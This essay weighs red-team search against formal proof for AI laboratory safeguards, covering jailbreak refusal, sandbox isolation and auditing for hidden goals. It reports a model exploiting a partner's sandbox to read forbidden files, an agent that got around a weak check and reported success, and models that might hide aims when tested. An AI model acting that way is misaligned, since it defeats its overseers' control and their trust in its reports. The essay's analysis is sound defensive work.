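Anthropic has reported regressions too. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes a loss of robustness to prompt injection that added safeguards offset. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without standing instructions, it gave unacceptable answers to 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. The instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website reduced both figures to about 0.5%. Developers who build on the model get Anthropic's classifiers but don't automatically get those instructions.

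In these accounts, the laboratories don't report how many jailbreaks they found in total, how long a typical repair took or how many jailbreaks came back in a new form. Ding and Le Goues calculated such figures for thousands of software bugs from OSS-Fuzz's public records. A laboratory could publish the counts and dates without describing the attacks.

### Where the laboratories use proof

The laboratories' descriptions of these safeguards do not include proof that they work. OpenAI encrypts copies of its strongest models, restricts who can open them, isolates its research networks and limits what data can leave those networks. It says that it strengthened its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, by continuously testing their boundaries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four kinds of measures that block harmful actions inside the company: security for the model's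 weights, sandboxes for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes and classifiers for internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

None of these descriptions mentions a formal proof about a model or the software that contains it. The laboratories may still use verified code, since some ordinary encryption libraries contain it. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show its interest in the method, but they are for other people's software.

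A sandbox is better suited to proof than a chatbot's answers are, because engineers can state exactly which files and network connections a program may reach. They also have a reason to want such a proof, because during outside testing Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox and read files beyond its permitted area. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The seL4 team proved that its kernel enforces access rules of this kind, although a modern sandbox depends on far more code than seL4 contains.

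Writing the proofs is also becoming easier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Engineers would still have to specify what the sandbox must prevent and check the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the operating system.

### Established software testing and outside auditors

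CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says that AI developers should use the methods software testers already have. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red-teaming belongs within the established framework for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating software, which people have used for over four decades. They reject three common reasons for treating AI as a special case:

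- AI can endanger people, but so can other software. Flaws in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths in the 1980s.
- AI must cope with unfamiliar situations, but so must the software that controls a car's brakes.
- AI behaves unpredictably, but ordinary programs can too, for instance when the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

The laboratories' experience supports much of the comparison with software testing. OpenAI's retesting of old jailbreaks and SecureBio's separate tests of each layer are both standard practice in software engineering. The comparison with flaky failures, which appear on some runs but not others, is weaker because they are a minority in ordinary software but the norm in a language model. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem as a limit on proof, but the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

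Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as evaluation by a third party. By that definition, OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours and Anthropic's automated attacker wouldn't count. This matters because a laboratory that tests its own model also chooses the oracle, the budget and which results to publish. Outside testers are more independent, but they still rely on the laboratory for access. Anthropic also made the final decision about Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks.

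On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor with access to internal records could establish how much a laboratory spends on testing, how many jailbreaks it has found and how quickly it fixes them. The public will learn these figures only if the auditors ask for them and the companies agree to publish them.

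## Dividing a laboratory's effort

A laboratory should spend its next dollar on testing or proof, whichever would prevent more harm. Nobody can calculate this exactly, but software companies have studied what each method costs and when it becomes worth the expense. Applying their experience to AI models takes a good deal of judgement.

### When to stop searching

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of finding the next bug with the expected cost of leaving it in the product. A company should keep fuzzing as long as

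X · ΔN + Y < q · T.

*X* is the cost of one test, ΔN is the number of tests needed to find the next bug, and *Y* is the cost of handling that bug. *T* is the cost of responding to a vulnerability that outsiders have found, and *q* is the chance that outsiders find this bug.

Suppose a response would cost $500,000, the chance of needing one is 20%, and handling a bug costs $10,000. The company can then spend up to $90,000 looking for the next bug. If its fuzzers cost $300 a day, it should stop after 300 consecutive days without finding an exploitable bug.

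If each further bug takes twice as many tests to find as the one before, as Böhme and Falk's law implies, having more at stake has little effect on how many bugs a company finds. A company willing to spend ten times as much on the next bug will find only about three more before it stops, since three doublings multiply the cost by eight.

Attackers can make the same calculation with their own gain in place of *T*. Microsoft expects that state-sponsored groups, which don't need to make a profit, will keep searching after a company has stopped. The formula also includes only the company's own losses. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, so an AI laboratory that used the formula unchanged would stop searching too early.

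The search can't reveal how many bugs remain. If a program has some frequent bugs and others that are a thousand times rarer, discoveries stop once the frequent ones have been found and resume only much later. Microsoft therefore recommends using a variety of fuzzers, and expects twelve different ones run for a month to do better than one run for a year. Likewise, a laboratory would probably learn more from several red teams with different methods than from extending one team's contract, though this is an inference from software.

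### Why proof pays late

The company Galois carries out formal methods projects for clients, and its *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* explains why most potential clients don't end up with a project. A few tests usually find a few bugs, so a client who pays for testing benefits immediately. In a proof project, engineers first write definitions and prove minor results, and most of the benefit comes only with the main theorem. A client with a small budget might get only the definitions.

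The work a proof will take is also hard to predict. For Amazon's cryptographic library AWS LibCrypto, Galois first proved the main theorems for fixed key sizes, then for keys of any size. The two versions looked very similar, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. A few awkward lines of code often take up most of the work, and engineers can rarely tell in advance which ones.

Planning would be easier if proof teams published the ratio of the effort spent proving each program to the effort spent writing it, as some proof engineers have proposed. For seL4, the proof took about 20 person-years and the design and programming took roughly four, a ratio of 5. Excluding the proof effort that went into general research and tools, the ratio is a little under 3.

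The two cost curves suggest when to switch from search to proof, although this is an inference. Suppose the last bug cost $10,000 to find and each further one costs twice as much as the one before. The next four will cost $20,000, $40,000, $80,000 and $160,000, or $300,000 in total. A $300,000 proof that rules out all such bugs is the better choice if more than four remain, but a poor one if only one does. Nobody knows how many remain, so the decision depends on an estimate. Böhme and Paul's hybrid method follows the same logic.

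Galois recommends starting with the methods that take the least effort, which are code review and ordinary tests, then moving to fuzzing and property-based testing, and only then to proof. This advice is credible because Galois makes its money from proofs. SHOLIS is a partial exception, because paper proofs on its specification found far more faults per day than unit testing did. A laboratory can therefore write down exactly what must never happen, and check that statement for gaps, before deciding whether to commit to a full proof.

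### Properties as a cheaper step

Property-based testing also requires someone to state a rule, but nobody has to prove it. For *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) conducted 30 interviews with developers who use the method at Jane Street, a trading firm. Ten participants said their property-based tests had found bugs that other methods missed. Sixteen said working out the rules slowed them down.

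These developers use the method when a good property is obvious, and rarely spend effort inventing a subtle one. The most common kind of property, which 17 participants had used, is that a program gives the same answers as a simpler or older version. Amazon's engineers tested ShardStore this way. One participant recommended the method for "a really good abstraction with a complicated implementation".

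Participants ran these tests during everyday programming and allowed them between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds, but they let fuzzers run for hours or days. One forgotten fuzzer ran for a year and a half. Eleven participants admitted that they didn't think hard enough about whether their tests were effective. Seven had checked by planting bugs in their own code, and a red team could do the same by planting failures in a model. Most participants liked the method and the interviewers do research on it, so the findings apply better to enthusiasts than to programmers in general.

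Testing properties is still useful after a proof. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) describes how engineers tested an authorization system after proving its core logic correct. They ran about 80 property checks on the whole system because the proof relied on assumptions about how the core connected to everything else. A new generator of well-formed inputs found 28% more problems before release than a hand-written generator and took 75% less effort to develop.

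### How AI changes both prices

AI agents can now write most of a proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching. The two researchers verified 6,657 lines of code in 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework. That is about 33 lines per person per day, compared with three for seL4, although the two proofs don't guarantee the same things.

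The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for each line of the kernel. Nobody had to read them, because a proof checker checked them automatically. The researchers still had to plan the proof and help design the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents also made maintenance easier. Every change to the kernel altered the whole compiled program and broke many proofs, but an agent repaired them within several hours each time.

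The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. One was a counter that could overflow and turn negative, like the midpoint in binary search. Another had survived because the developers had tested the kernel only on an emulator. The emulator starts in a different mode from the one the hardware specification requires, while the proof's model followed the specification more closely.

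Other results from 2026 are less impressive. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 software projects. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap fits Galois's description of proof as work whose benefits come late. Agents sometimes succeeded by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one. A laboratory can do the same where speed matters less than safety.

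Published prices for using AI agents to prove programs correct vary widely. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies an earlier agent's average of $12.60 per problem by the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in the seL4 proof, which gives $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. At $200,000 per person-year, the 11 person-years that people spent on the same proof would cost $2.2 million, so the saving would be modest. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of 62 cents and 28 minutes per program for writing specifications and attempting proofs. A price per problem is hard to interpret without the problem's size and the agent's success rate. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) points out that every proof the checker accepts certifies the program equally, so a more expensive proof is no more convincing.

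Writing a specification may soon take more work than proving that software meets it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 fixed faults in real software. Once they had a specification, requiring a proof changed their token use by less than 6%. Agents that had to produce both the specification and the proof used 438,000 input tokens per task, compared with 200,000 for the unaided baseline. If this holds for larger programs, laboratories will have a greater need for people who can say precisely what a system must not do than for people who can write proofs.

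AI has also made search more productive. According to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models, so easier search helps defenders only if they fix the bugs before attackers find them.

### Joining a tested part to a proved one

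Testing produces a failure rate, while proof produces a claim that failures are impossible. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine these two kinds of evidence. One of its examples is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. A much simpler, hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, so the plant is in danger only if both systems fail when it needs to shut down.

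Suppose the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one has any dangerous flaw at all. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a flawed simple system fails every time the complex one does. The pair's failure probability is then at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 demands.

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs in this way, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. They can use the 1% because it is the probability that the simple system has a flaw at all. Whether it has one doesn't change from demand to demand, so engineers learn nothing about that when the complex system fails on a hard demand.

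This greatly reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, about 3,000 representative tests without a failure support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, whereas supporting a limit of one in 100,000 by testing the pair directly would take about 300,000. But the limit of one in 100,000 is an average over two very different cases. Over a million demands, there is a 99% chance that the barrier is flawless and nothing goes wrong, and a 1% chance of up to about 1,000 failures.

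The calculation holds only under these conditions:

- Either part can prevent the harm without the other's help.
- The proved part is so simple that people can reasonably believe it has no dangerous flaw. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, repeat this restriction.
- The tests of the complex part use the same mix of demands as real operation, and the oracle judges them correctly.
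- Nobody has found a failure in the finished barrier. One failure destroys the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the part must then be replaced in its entirety.
- The two parts share no cause of failure, such as a mistaken requirement.

The last condition is never completely certain, so Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for shared causes. They suggest one in 100,000, which doubles the limit to one in 50,000. A better proof then hardly helps, because the allowance accounts for half the total. They admit that engineers have no experience assigning a probability to perfection, and they chose 1% as a cautious figure.

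A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a shared cause can defeat a backup. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel couldn't send its commands. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and it wrongly classed one of them as healthy. Because the monitor couldn't act alone, it wasn't an independent barrier.

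An attacker changes the calculation too, although Littlewood and Rushby consider only random demands. Someone who knows how to make the tested part fail can do so every time, which raises its failure rate from 0.001 to 1. The pair's chance of failure is then at most 1%, which is the chance that the proved part has a flaw. This is still much better than a filter that stops 99% of attempts, because a persistent attacker will eventually get past the filter, while repeated attempts don't help if the proved part has no flaw.

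### Five questions for each task

The answers to five questions largely determine how a laboratory should divide its effort on a given task between searching for failures and proving their absence. The questions follow from the evidence on software, but how much weight to give each one is a judgement.

The choice between testing and proof depends most on whether anyone can specify the property exactly, because a proof needs a specification. The next factor is how rare failures must be. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support limits down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, so stricter limits call for proof or a second barrier. Proof is more valuable when there is an adversary, because failure rates measured on ordinary inputs no longer apply. If fixes are local, earlier tests and proofs remain mostly valid after a repair. The size of the component largely determines whether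 a proof is practical. At the xv6 rate, two people would need about 42 years to verify a million lines.

The table applies these questions to three tasks. Its percentages are shares of the effort for each task. No study has measured the best split for any of the tasks, and the percentages could easily be off by 20 points.

| | Isolation code around an agent | Refusing dangerous requests | Hidden misbehaviour in a model's goals |
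|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specification | Mostly | No | No |
| Tolerable failures | Almost none | Depends on the danger | Almost none |
| Adversary | Possibly the agent | Users | Possibly the model |
| Local fix | Usually | Only for filters around the model | No |
| Size | Thousands of lines, if kept small | The whole model and its filters | The whole model |
| Proof / search | 60% / 40% | 5% / 95% | 10% / 90% |

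### The isolation code around an agent

Engineers can state most of an agent's access limits exactly, and a mistake in the code that enforces them usually has a small fix. But a typical sandbox relies on a large operating system, which would take far too long to verify. The laboratory should therefore start by moving every decision about access into a small component and treating the rest of the system as untrusted. The 60% allotted to proof includes this redesign and the specification.

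Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem is an example of what the money could buy. It implies that no unverified program running in the xv6 sandbox can corrupt the kernel or change files, except those the sandbox passes to it already open. The theorem doesn't rule out one program reading another's data, or guarantee that the system keeps running.

The 40% for search should go mostly to what the proof doesn't cover, such as leaks between programs, faulty hardware and mistaken settings. Testers should also attack the permitted connections, because an agent with legitimate access to a company's email can do a lot of damage without escaping.

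### Refusal of dangerous requests

Nearly all the effort has to go to search, because there is no exact definition of a dangerous answer and no verifier for models of this size. The 5% for proof goes to the ordinary software around the model. Engineers could prove, for example, that no answer reaches a user without passing through the safety classifier, or that a banned account can't send further requests.

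Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication doesn't apply to a model and its classifier. Both learned their behaviour from examples, so neither is plausibly perfect, and a disguised request may fool both. The laboratory therefore has to attack them together to learn how often both fail, and also separately, as SecureBio did.

Within the 95%, automated attacks suit known styles of jailbreak, and human experts are more useful for inventing new ones. Perhaps a fifth should go to checking the oracle, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, since its errors can outnumber the real successes. Microsoft's stopping rule can guide the rest if ΔN counts the attempts needed to find a new kind of jailbreak rather than another example of an old one. For the most dangerous requests, *T* is so large that testers who follow the rule will rarely stop.

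### Hidden misbehaviour in a model's goals

A model might learn an aim that its developers didn't intend and behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Such an aim has no exact specification, and good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence against it. No source here proves that a model lacks hidden aims, so this division of effort is entirely an inference.

Most of the 90% for search should pay for people to look for such aims, but a substantial part should measure how well they look. A laboratory can train some models to have a hidden aim and ask auditors who don't know which models these are to find it. Suppose the auditors succeed with 60% of them, and the laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden aim. If they find nothing, and would never report one by mistake, the chance falls to

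(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%.

These numbers are invented, and the real chance would be higher if aims that arise by accident are harder to detect than planted ones. Repeating the same audit would achieve little, because the auditors would probably miss the same things again.

The 10% for proof should go to proving limits that hold whatever the model's aims are, such as a rule that no agent can approve its own changes to the code. If there is a 4.3% chance that the model has a hidden aim and an independent 1% chance that the limit is flawed, the chance of both is about 0.04%. That figure covers only harm that requires getting past the limit, so it excludes harm from subtly bad advice, for example.

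The two chances may not be independent if the model helped to build the barrier. A proof checker wouldn't detect that the model left something important out of the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One of the agents got around a weak check and reported success. People, or at least a different model, should write the barrier's specification.

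### Spending nearly everything on search

A laboratory could argue that even these small shares for proof are too large. Its best-documented failures are jailbreaks, which nobody can specify. A red team can report a useful result within days, while half a proof may be almost useless. Search is also improving quickly, as Mozilla's 423 fixes show. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop a user from persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. And every proof needs tests of its assumptions, so the laboratory would need to invest in testing anyway.

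This argument is convincing for the model's answers, where search already gets 95%. It is much weaker for isolation code, which has a specification. A record of searches finding no bugs in that code can lose most of its value when someone invents a better search method, as GStreamer's did. An agent trying to escape may find such a method itself. A proof holds against any attacker, however skilled, as long as its assumptions are true.

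### Moving much more towards proof

Galois uses the same Firefox figures to argue for proof. Defenders have to find every bug an attacker could use, because an attacker needs only one. If AI makes bugs easy to find, Galois expects defenders who fix them one at a time to lose. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once, and AI is making proofs easier to write. A laboratory could also argue for starting on proofs now, because learning to write good specifications takes time and its future agents will be more capable attackers.

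The argument is strong for small, critical components, so proof gets the larger share of the isolation budget. It doesn't extend to everything a laboratory runs. Firefox is much larger than xv6, and defenders who get a new model before attackers do can fix many bugs first. Some of the assumptions will also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters and a faulty key calculation that passed every proof obligation. Only weaker checks, such as tests and human review, could catch such errors.

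Managers may also overestimate what a proof covers. For AWS LibCrypto, Galois listed 30 or 40 caveats about what its theorems did and didn't mean. In its experience, a client's engineers simplify such a list for their managers, the managers leave it out, and the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. A laboratory that makes this mistake might give an agent more freedom because its sandbox is "proved", even though the proof didn't cover the connection the agent later misuses.
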